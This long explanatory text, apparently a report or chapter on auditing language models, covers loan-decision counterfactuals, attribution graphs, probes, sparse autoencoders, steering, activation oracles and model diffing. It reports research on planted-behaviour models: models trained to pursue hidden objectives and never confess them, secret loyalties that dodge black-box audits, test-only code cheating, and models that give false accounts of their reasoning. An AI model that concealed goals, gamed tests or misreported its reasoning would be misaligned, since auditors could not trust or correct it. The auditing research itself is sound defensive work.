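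An outside auditor rarely knows whether a reward, penalty or filter was applied to a model's reasoning text, because developers who release only weights seldom describe their reward signals. The auditor should ask, but a developer that hasn't checked carefully could wrongly answer no, since a penalty can be applied by accident, as Google's was. Without reliable records, an auditor should treat any mention of the applicant's postcode in a trace as a lead worth testing, but shouldn't take its absence as evidence that the postcode played no part.

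### Changing the application and measuring the effect

Auditors can test a suspected cause by changing it and running the model again. A counterfactual is a version of the input with a minimal change that flips the decision, and a counterfactual explanation describes that change in a plain sentence. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) gives the example of a loan that would have been approved if the applicant's salary had been £50,000 instead of £35,000.

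Because a language model's answers vary between runs, the auditor has to count. Suppose the auditor runs each version of the application 100 times, letting the model write a new trace every time:

| Version of the application | Times declined out of 100 |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 73 |
| Same facts in a different order | 70 |
| Age 49 instead of 29 | 70 |
| Balance of £2,000 instead of £400 | 67 |
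| Salary of £50,000 instead of £35,000 | 36 |
| No time out of work | 31 |
| Salary of £50,000 and no time out of work | 28 |

The reordered version is a control, because it changes nothing that should matter. For the time out of work, the usual test for chance gives:

z = (0.73 − 0.31) ÷ √(0.52 × 0.48 × 2/100) ≈ 5.9

That is far above even the threshold of about 2.6 that corrects for six comparisons. For the account balance, z is only 0.9. The balance may have a small effect, but 100 runs are too few to distinguish it from chance.

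The trace therefore left out a factor, the time out of work, that mattered at least as much as the salary. The last row also shows that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Removing the time out of work cuts the declines from 73 to 31 at a salary of £35,000, but only from 36 to 28 at £50,000. A vendor's chart that assigned "55% of the decision" to one factor and "45%" to the other would hide this.

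Applicants can read too much into a counterfactual. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of an applicant whose bank attributes a refusal to a low account balance. The applicant will try to infer what behaviour would lead to approval, but the natural inferences can be wrong when the model has a complicated boundary between approval and refusal. A model might approve an applicant with a salary of £50,000 but refuse the same applicant at £55,000, perhaps because the higher salary is unusual for their job title. The auditor should test several salaries before telling anyone that a higher one helps.

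The edits can cause similar trouble. Raising the salary while leaving the job title and tax record alone produces an application no real person would submit, and the model may react to the mismatch. It is better to change related details together, or to compare real applications that differ mainly in one respect.

Some factors are also useless as advice to an applicant. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that borrowers can act on their income or credit score but not on their age. An auditor should test age anyway, because any effect it had would matter to the bank.

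The biggest limitation is that an auditor tests only the factors that someone thought of. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates much of the search, using other language models to help find factors that change decisions but rarely appear in the model's stated reasoning. One of its three main tests covers loan approval, using 2,500 synthetic applications. The method compares paired decisions and corrects for the number of factors tested. Such a search can show that a model tends to penalise a characteristic across many applications, but the auditor still has to rerun a particular application to find out whether that characteristic affected the decision.

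### Tracing the computation inside the model

Changing the input shows which parts of it affected the answer, but not how the model used them. Attribution graphs are meant to show the steps from the words of the prompt, through the model's features, to the score of the next token. They require white-box access.

The difficulty is that the units in a model's feed-forward networks rarely correspond to one recognisable concept each. Researchers therefore train a transcoder for each network. This substitute learns to produce the same output from the same input, but does so through a large set of features, few of which are active at once. (Sparse autoencoders, a related tool, reconstruct a model's activations instead of imitating one of its parts.) To trace an answer, the software puts the transcoders in place of the feed-forward networks and adds an error term for whatever each transcoder gets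 wrong on this prompt. It also holds the attention pattern fixed. Each direct contribution is then a simple product:

contribution = activation of the source feature × weight of its connection to the target

Suppose the auditor shortens the loan application to a few lines and has the model answer in one word. "Decline" gets a logit 1.0 higher than "approve", so the model picks "decline" 73% of the time if it considers only those two words. The graph might divide that margin up as follows:

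| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution towards "decline" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for time out of work | 3 | 0.4 | +1.2 |
| Feature for low salary | 2 | 0.3 | +0.6 |
| Feature for rent paid on time | 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Error terms | – | – | +0.7 |
| Total | | | +1.0 |

The error terms are the part of the computation that the graph leaves unexplained. Here they make up 0.7 of the 4.0 points of total contribution, counting both directions, or about 18%. But the named features favour "decline" by only 0.3, so most of the final margin comes from computation that nobody has labelled. That computation might involve the applicant's postcode, and the graph couldn't show it. The error terms' share varies from prompt to prompt, so an auditor has to report it for each graph.

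The auditor can test the graph by switching off the feature for time out of work, which should remove 1.2 points and move the model towards approval. If the full model still declines, the graph is incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe one reason this happens, the Hydra effect, in which another part of the model can take over when an intervention blocks one route to an answer.

Researchers have used attribution graphs to catch models giving false explanations of their own answers. Barez and colleagues recount two cases from work on Anthropic's Claude models. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using features that work like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the method of carrying digits taught in schools. In the other case, a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation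 that ended in 4, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find an intermediate value that would lead to that answer.

Anyone can now use the open-source tool circuit-tracer to draw such graphs for some open-weight models, and the website Neuronpedia displays graphs for selected models (*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, 2025). But someone must first train transcoders for each model, and most published graphs come from small models. *CodeCircuit* (2026) used a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion, whereas DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion.

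Prompt length is an even more serious obstacle for the bank. *CodeCircuit* skipped prompts of more than 550 characters, and many loan applications have covering letters longer than that. It also kept at most 8,192 features per graph, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) kept the 7,500 most influential, because larger graphs need too much memory. People then have to interpret the important features and group them, and they could choose flattering labels.

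Reasoning models add a further problem because each graph explains only one token. If the model has already written two pages concluding that the bank should decline, a graph of the word "decline" may show little more than the model copying its own conclusion. The auditor would have to find the passages where the model formed that conclusion and graph those tokens too. The method also holds attention fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to the line about time out of work.

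### Looking for the answer in the training text

The auditor may also want to know where the model learned to treat time out of work as a warning sign. This requires access to the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool that the Allen Institute for AI built for the fully open OLMo models. The tool compares an answer with all 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, used to train the model.

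The tool first finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. This is fast because its index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The tool then keeps up to about one stretch for every 20 tokens in the answer, choosing those made up of the least common words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how well they match the whole conversation. The search took about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens.

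On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top document for each answer at 1.82 on average, so many matches are only loosely related to the question. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match doesn't mean the document caused the answer. If the loan recommendation contains the phrase "irregular employment history", OLMoTrace might find ten banking websites that use it. That would show where the model could have picked up the wording, but not why it declined this applicant.

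Exact matching also misses close copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranked, because each new name broke the match. Rewording a sentence about lending would also break the match.

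Influence functions estimate a training document's causal effect on an answer, meaning how the answer would change if the document had counted for slightly more in training. The calculation starts from two gradients, each a list with one number per weight. One shows how to adjust the weights to make the answer more likely, and the other shows how to adjust them to make the document more likely. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the document probably made the answer more likely. The full method also corrects for how strongly the weights interact. Liu and colleagues call influence functions effective on a small scale but intractable for trillions of tokens.

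These methods can still be useful at the bank. If the bank fine-tuned the model on 5,000 of its own past loan decisions, it has those records even if the original developer withholds its training data. The auditor can look for the past decisions that most influenced this one, then retrain the model without them and check whether it still penalises time out of work. If it does, the penalty probably came from elsewhere, such as the base model or the bank's other records.

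### What the auditor can say about the loan

Each method supports a different statement, and none of them can stand in for the others:

| Evidence | What the auditor could say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | "The model's written reasoning cited the salary and did not mention the time out of work." | Whether the salary mattered, and what else did |
| Changed applications | "Without the time out of work, the model would have declined 31 times in 100 instead of 73." | How the model used the information, and the effect of details nobody changed |
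| Attribution graph | "On a shortened application, a feature for time out of work pushed the model towards declining, and switching it off reversed the answer." | Whether the same happens on the full application, after a long trace |
| Training text | Usually nothing. With public data, "The model's phrase about employment history also appears in these ten documents." | Whether those documents affected the decision |

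Whatever the law requires the bank to disclose, its letter to the applicant should be based on the results from the changed applications. It could say that the model recommended declining because of a salary of £35,000 combined with six months out of work, and that a change in either would probably have led to approval. Since the applicant can't undo the time out of work or easily earn another £15,000 a year, the auditor should also test changes the applicant could make, such as a £6,000 loan or a year in the current job.

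The model approved the identical application in 27 of 100 runs, so this applicant was turned down partly by chance. No trace or graph of the original run would have shown this. The bank could make its decisions more consistent by running the model 11 times and following the majority, which would decline this application about 95% of the time.

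## Searching the model's internals for hidden behaviour

The loan auditor had a decision to explain and could test each suspected cause. An auditor searching for unknown behaviour has no such starting point, and the behaviour may not have appeared in any test so far. With open weights, the auditor can also examine the model's activations. If a model has learned to favour one country's interests, there may be signs of it in the activations even while the outputs look normal.

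Auditors have six main tools for finding such signs:

| Tool | What the auditor gets | What the auditor needs besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A score for one chosen property | Labelled examples of that property |
| Logit lens | The tokens that score highest partway through the layers | Nothing |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features | A network trained on activations from a large body of text, with labels for its features |
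| Steering vector | The model's answers with one direction strengthened or weakened | Contrasting pairs of prompts |
| Activation oracle | An answer to a question about an activation | A second model trained on activations with known content |
| Natural language autoencoder | A description of an activation in ordinary words | Two more models, trained together |

Researchers test these tools on planted-behaviour models, which they train to have a hidden behaviour. The tools have helped in some cases, but methods that need fewer resources and use only the model's outputs have often done better.

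### Probes and the logit lens

A linear probe scores an activation vector *x* for one property:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*w* · *x* + *b*))

To build a probe for false statements, the auditor might record activations while the model reads 500 true statements and 500 false ones. The auditor then fits the numbers in *w* and the constant *b* so that the formula gives high probabilities for the false statements and low probabilities for the true ones.

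Probes take little enough compute to run on every token a model processes, but they can measure the wrong thing. If most of the false statements in a probe's training data were about politics, the probe may have learned to detect politics. A high score also shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. Probes don't always outperform simpler methods either. On the censored Qwen3 models, a probe did no better than having the model check its own answers. The biggest limitation is that auditors can only probe for properties they have already thought of.

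The logit lens requires no such guess. A model normally scores tokens only after its last layer, but the auditor can apply the same scoring to the residual stream at an earlier layer:

logit of a token at layer *l* = residual stream after layer *l* · the token's stored vector

In the example of the French capital, the stored vectors were (1, 0, 1) for "Paris", (0, 0, 1) for "Lyon" and (0, 1, 1) for "the". If the stream halfway through the model is (1, 0, 1), the logits are 2, 1 and 1, so "Paris" is already the most likely, at 58%.

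An auditor mostly looks for tokens that score highly partway through the model but don't appear in the output. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026), a large comparison of auditing tools, therefore kept only the positions where the lens's predictions clearly differed from the model's final predictions.

The logit lens works badly in early layers, where the model may represent information in different directions from those it uses in the final layer. A newer version, the Jacobian lens, corrects for this. Both can return only single tokens. If a model favours Russia in policy discussions, the lens might return "Moscow" at an odd moment, and the auditor would have to guess the bias from that word.

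### Sparse autoencoders and steering

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. It does this in two steps:

features = max(0, *E x* + *b*)

reconstruction = *D* × features + *c*

Training sets the numbers in *E*, *D*, *b* and *c*. *E* turns the activation into a much longer list of features, and max(0, …) replaces negative entries with zero. *D* turns the features back into an activation. Training minimises:

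loss = ‖*x* − reconstruction‖² + λ × sum of the features

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ. Suppose λ is 0.1. A reconstruction with a squared error of 0.5 and feature values that add up to 5 has a loss of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. A more accurate one, with an error of 0.1 and feature values that add up to 12, has a loss of 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.3. Training favours the less accurate reconstruction because its loss is lower. The penalty is there to keep the list of active features short enough for a person to read, but it also leads the SAE to discard part of the activation, and the hidden behaviour could be in that part.

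Someone then has to label the features, usually by having a language model read the passages where each one is most active. A label may fit those passages and be wrong elsewhere. SAEs can also lack a feature for the concept that matters. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call these coverage gaps unpredictable. They are most likely for concepts that were rare in the SAE's training text. (Crosscoders, which learn one set of features for two models, extend the same idea.)

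Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The auditor collects activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as honest and dishonest answers, and subtracts one average from the other:

*v* = average on honest answers − average on dishonest answers

*x* becomes *x* + α*v*

The first line is the same subtraction that finds the refusal direction for abliteration. In the second line, α sets how strongly *v* is added. If adding *v* makes the model describe a behaviour it had concealed, the auditor can investigate that behaviour further.

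But the vector includes every difference between the two sets, not only honesty. If α is too large, the output degenerates. Sometimes a vector doesn't work. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) dropped xylophones from a list of concepts because their xylophone vector did not make Qwen3-8B talk about xylophones. An auditor should also steer with a random vector of the same length, since any large disturbance can change an answer.

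### Tools that answer in words

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as part of its input and answers questions about them, such as "Does the model think it is being tested?" Researchers train it on cases where they know the answer. For example, they instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, give the oracle activations from that conversation, and ask it what the conversation will be about.

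Oracles are convenient, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente's team found that simple rewordings raised or lowered their oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle why a model had given a particular answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, it produced a confident but irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid this problem by leaving out the question. One copy of the model, the verbaliser V, receives a single activation *h* and writes a description of it. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor R, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Researchers train both to minimise:

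loss = average of ‖*h* − R(V(*h*))‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the NLA's loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives a loss of 1.0 and the NLA's loss is 0.3, the NLA explains 70% of the variance. They reached 60–80%. They first trained both copies on descriptions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of what a language model might be processing as it read a passage. Without this step, some verbalisers began producing garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode.

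Anthropic, which developed the method, has released training code and trained NLAs for several open-weight models. An auditor whose model isn't covered needs a lot of computing power to train one. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Running an NLA also takes a lot of computation. At about 500 tokens per description, describing every token of a 2,000-token reasoning trace would take a million tokens. An auditor of a fine-tuned model may be able to reuse the base model's NLA. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that NLAs largely carry over to fine-tuned versions.

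The descriptions read well, which makes their errors more likely to mislead. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente's team recommends reading for general themes and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. *Train the Model, Not the Reader (2026)* likewise judges each claim in a description separately.

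Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training goal itself. A good reconstruction shows that the description was enough to identify the activation, but not that the description was true. Similarly, a witness who mentions "the doctor in the red coat" may lead the police to the right person even if that person is a dentist.

Bazzani and Mossing's results support this objection. As they trained NLAs for longer on Qwen3-8B, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying how the model had solved a maths problem or when a book was written. Adding a short final stage that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate. However, the judge could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation, so this stage neither rewarded nor penalised claims about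 the model's inner state, which are the ones an auditor most wants to rely on.

### Anthropic's blind exercise

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test of human auditors. One group of researchers taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, have 52 flaws. One of these invented flaws was that reward models give high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. The researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and never to admit why. It also exploited flaws it hadn't been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models.

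Four teams who did not know the model's hidden objective investigated it and had to explain its odd behaviour. Anthropic gave them different levels of access to the model. The three teams that also had a sample of its training data found the objective. The fourth team had no training data and did not find it.

The exercise can't prove that access to the training data explains why some teams succeeded, because there were only four teams and their access to the model also varied. But the successful teams all reached the answer by finding the few training documents that described the flaws. An auditor of a typical open-weight model could not have done this.

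The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", then looked through the active SAE features until it found one connected with documents about reward models. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data with the same sentence worked equally well, so the team's success is not clear evidence that SAEs can read hidden knowledge out of a model.

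The SAE did better when the starting point was the model's recipe for a chocolate omelette. A search based on the recipe returned only other recipes, while the SAE also showed features for reward-model flaws. The researchers switched those features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to include chocolate.

Anthropic later used a similar model to test NLAs, with AI agents as the auditors. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data found the objective 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other internal tools. This is the best evidence that an internal tool can partly make up for missing training data.

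The success also depended on choosing the right layer, which a real auditor would have to do without knowing where the relevant feature was. The NLA that worked read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had located the feature. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through did not mention reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, after deciding that the old rules gave too little. The change may be fair, but it favours the tool they were testing.

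### What AuditBench measured

AuditBench uses 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it.

At this stage, the models confessed too readily to make a realistic test. In a summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. The researchers therefore used two methods to train each model not to confess. Some versions were trained only on examples of good concealment. Others were also trained on their earlier confessions, marked as mistakes, which cut the rates to about 2% and 1% respectively.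 Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it had one other tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it had to submit up to ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. It made 16 attempts at every model with each tool.

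| What the agent had | Success across the 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus plain text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Chat plus continuing the user's turn, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat plus starting the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat plus any one of these three methods, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat plus results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
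| Chat plus honesty steering | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results. The work on censored Qwen models used the same three methods as the helper, but continuing the user's turn failed there.

The overall success rate of 58.0% combines very different results for document-trained and conversation-trained models. Plain text completion with a helper succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts in the two groups of document-trained models, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the conversation-trained ones. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce such documents when asked to continue a text. Much of the tool's success is therefore due to how the researchers planted the behaviour.

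The five internal tools were honesty steering, a second steering method, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles. Their average effect also depended on training:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Average effect of internal tools, compared with chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples of concealment | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Examples of concealment | About zero |
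| Documents | Confessions marked as mistakes | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Confessions marked as mistakes | −3.8 points |

These effects roughly cancel out, but honesty steering accounts for most of the harm. The other four tools averaged about three points above chat. Activation oracles and the second steering method, which used prompts that drew out confessions, did best. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any group.

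One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with an SAE, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 when it used a helper to start the model's answer. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. No internal tool helped the agent find this behaviour, but using a helper to continue the user's turn revealed it in 15 of 16 attempts, because the model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic.

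The scoring makes the agent look more effective than it would be in practice. A deployer who receives ten suspicions, one of them correct, still has to investigate all ten. Every model in the benchmark also has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would raise a serious false suspicion about a harmless model.

### Why good evidence may not help the agent

Some of the tools performed well when Sheshadri and colleagues checked the outputs for information about the hidden behaviour, but often made no difference when an agent had to use them.

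In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion without a helper, the agent never used it. When the agent could write the first words of the model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have produced anyway. Helpers made such a difference because they ran the prompts whether or not the agent would have.

A tool can also distract the agent from more effective methods. Honesty steering often made models falsely report faults, and the agent then spent its limited budget investigating them. Petri had a similar effect. Agents that read its results questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to follow up what Petri had flagged. The agent discovered one model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts with chat alone, but in only 37 with Petri's results.

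An agent can see the right evidence and still fail to draw the right conclusion. One model cheated at programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. The feature is obviously relevant to someone who already knows about the cheating, but the agent had to pick it out from thousands of entries. The researchers recorded the 50 most active features at every token of 50 prompts, which makes 50,000 entries before filtering if the prompts averaged 20 tokens.

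Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri's team suggests that additions such as the helper may matter less as agents become more capable. Better agents should at least remember to use their tools, but they may not be able to find a cause that isn't in the evidence.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues have argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. AuditBench's results appear to contradict this, since its three best tools used only the model's outputs.

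But all three tools require control over the chat template or the start of the model's answer. Anyone with the weights has this control, while a closed chat service doesn't have to allow it. AuditBench shows that auditors with this kind of access often do better by prompting the model than by reading its activations, but it doesn't show that they could do as well through an ordinary chat window.

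In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what internal tools add. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. One group of models also learned to explain the true rule, another learned to explain a false one, and a third was not trained to explain. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one internal tool, and had to predict others.

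When the models' explanations were true, reading them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When explanations were missing or false, the best internal methods, which used gradients, raised accuracy by three to five points. The gradients measure how much the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits would change if each fact changed slightly. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

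Zhong's team also proved a limit on what any internal tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* ÷ 2)

Here *I* is the information the tool's output provides about the model's decision beyond what the auditor already has, measured in nats (a fair coin toss provides 0.69). If *I* is 0.02, the tool can add at most ten percentage points, however the auditor uses it. If the model has already explained its rule truthfully, *I* is close to zero. Access to the internals is therefore most valuable in the case that should worry the auditor most, when the model's own account is misleading.

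There is also direct evidence that prompting can fail. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that black-box audits detected a narrow secret loyalty only when the auditor knew whom it served, and usually missed it even then. In earlier work they cite, simple linear probes detected some models with triggered behaviour.

Casper and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds, but on narrow grounds. Prompting can't elicit some behaviours, and gradients, probes and NLAs have each found something that other methods missed. An auditor with limited time should still start with plain text completion and the other prompting methods, using a helper to generate many prompts, and then use internal tools to look for anything the prompts didn't reveal.

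### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

All these scores come from behaviours that researchers deliberately added, usually by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Such training can leave obvious traces. For example, if researchers train a model to keep the word "ship" secret, an auditor can look for concepts that are active when the model starts its answer but absent from the prompt, and "ship" will often stand out.

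A natural behaviour may leave no such anomaly. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use. In one case, Gemma 3 gave the wrong range for a short function in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to one in 30. The original names were in the prompt, so a list of active concepts would include "max" and "min" whether or not they caused the mistake.

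The researchers collected many such cases in Gemma 3 and Qwen3-8B and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Agents with SAEs, activation oracles or NLAs did no better than agents that saw only the conversation. Changing the agent from Claude Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made no difference, nor did having another model refine the prompts overnight. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly included the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

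Several developers of these tools co-wrote the study, so they had little reason to want this result. However, the study tests a different skill from AuditBench. Its agents had to judge a proposed cause, whereas an auditor may only need a hint of where to look. The test also excluded steering and all other interventions, and it covered only behaviours that a simple edit can explain. For those, an auditor can just make the edit, as with the loan application.

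Even among planted behaviours, the training method strongly affects how easily tools can find them. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless behaviours in models with about one billion parameters. One was a tendency to mention submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed each behaviour about equally often, but the tools' success still varied widely. Behaviours were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed the examples into the model's normal training, which is closer to how a natural behaviour would arise. They were generally much harder to find in models trained on the outputs of another model with a planted behaviour.

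These results suggest that the usual benchmarks make internal tools look better than they are, but there is also some evidence that a badly damaged model can make a tool look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a behaviour often damages the model's other abilities. Zhong's models scored only 86% as high as their base model on a chat test. When Wang's team retrained 80 of them with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most at finding the hidden rule in the models that regained the most general ability. Among 19 of Szablewski's models, the lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

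Anthropic has also used NLAs to investigate behaviour that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the answer began. This led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. However, they needed the training data to confirm the cause, and Karvonen's team found that Claude Opus could guess it from a description of the behaviour alone.

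NLAs may be more useful for finding out whether a model recognises a test, since prompting can't determine that. On one coding benchmark, Anthropic found signs of this in the NLA's descriptions for 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check these figures against what the model represented. But the signs became less common when researchers made test prompts more realistic, and more common when they steered the model towards representing the situation as a test. The measure is therefore reasonable for comparing two versions of a test, but not for stating how often a model recognises one.

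Published success rates may therefore be a poor guide to how well the tools work on the housing office's model. Because the weights are open, the office's auditor can test the tools on that model. The auditor's colleagues could plant harmless behaviours in several copies, using different training methods, and leave other copies unchanged. The auditor would then search all the copies without knowing which were which. If a tool misses most of the planted behaviours, finding nothing in the real model gives little reassurance. Its warnings are also weak evidence if it raises as many suspicions about the unchanged copies as about the altered ones.

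## Comparing a model with its base version or with another model

An auditor looking for hidden behaviour in a model can compare it with a similar model and examine only the differences, instead of searching the whole model. Researchers call this model diffing, after the "diff" tools that programmers use to review changes to software. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who has to approve an update to a million-line program and reads only the 50 lines that changed.

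The parallel is imperfect, because fine-tuning can change billions of weights by tiny amounts, and the auditor still has to work out which changes matter. A comparison also can't reveal a fault that both models share. If the housing office's vendor fine-tuned Qwen, and Qwen already treated applications in Polish more harshly, the two models may look alike on this point. The reference model should therefore be one the auditor has already tested.

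What the auditor can compare depends on how the two models are related:

| Situation | Example | What the auditor can compare |
|---|---|---|
| A model and its base | Qwen3-8B and a copy fine-tuned on housing applications | Outputs, activations and weights |
| An old version and a new one | Two releases under the same name | Outputs, plus activations and weights if the new version is a further-trained copy of the old one |
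| Two unrelated models | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B | Outputs, and activations once software has learned to match them |

Subtracting weights makes sense only if both models have their units in the same order, so it is no use for unrelated models.

### Comparing answers

Comparing outputs takes the fewest resources and works for any pair of models. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis. A judge model then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. This worked about as well as a more elaborate method that runs the answers through a sparse autoencoder.

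The researchers compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found undocumented changes in style. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%. They also tested a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that this model gave harmful advice applied to only 17 of 500 prompts (3.4%), but it correctly identified the model on all 17. An auditor who looked only for common differences would have missed the harmful advice.

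Neither method worked on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. The assumption rarely showed in its answers, so there was almost nothing to compare.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) added a stricter statistical check. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers on a topic and describes how the two models differ. Another scores new answers against that description without being given the name of the model that wrote them. These scores are used to calculate an AUC, the probability that a random answer from one model scores higher than a random answer from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The researchers also corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

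Pope and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with the version that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning. On prompts about personality and values, 108 of 135 hypotheses passed, with an average AUC of 0.74. The DeepSeek version more often described itself as an AI without goals of its own and favoured human supervision. They suggest that it learned this from R1, which DeepSeek had trained with human feedback. But the original Llama rambled and adopted invented personas, as models without chat training tend to do, so almost any chat training might have produced part of the difference.

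In another of their tests, they edited just ten facts in a Llama 3 model, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model then brought up Albanian, Belarusian and Soviet politics in response to unrelated prompts, and often described entertainers as political figures. A standard yes-or-no personality test had shown almost no change.

The results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. For a Llama 2 model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 hypotheses from the personality prompts passed, but about 10 of 50 did when the model had to complete statements about named subjects. The housing office should therefore use real applications as prompts, as well as general questions.

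### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

An auditor with both sets of weights can run the same text through both models and subtract the activations:

δ = activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the base model

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged δ over 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, separately for each of the first five tokens. They then looked at which tokens the averaged δ pointed towards and used it to steer the model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top tokens included "Culinary", and when steered, the model answered a request for a joke with a method for baking a cake.

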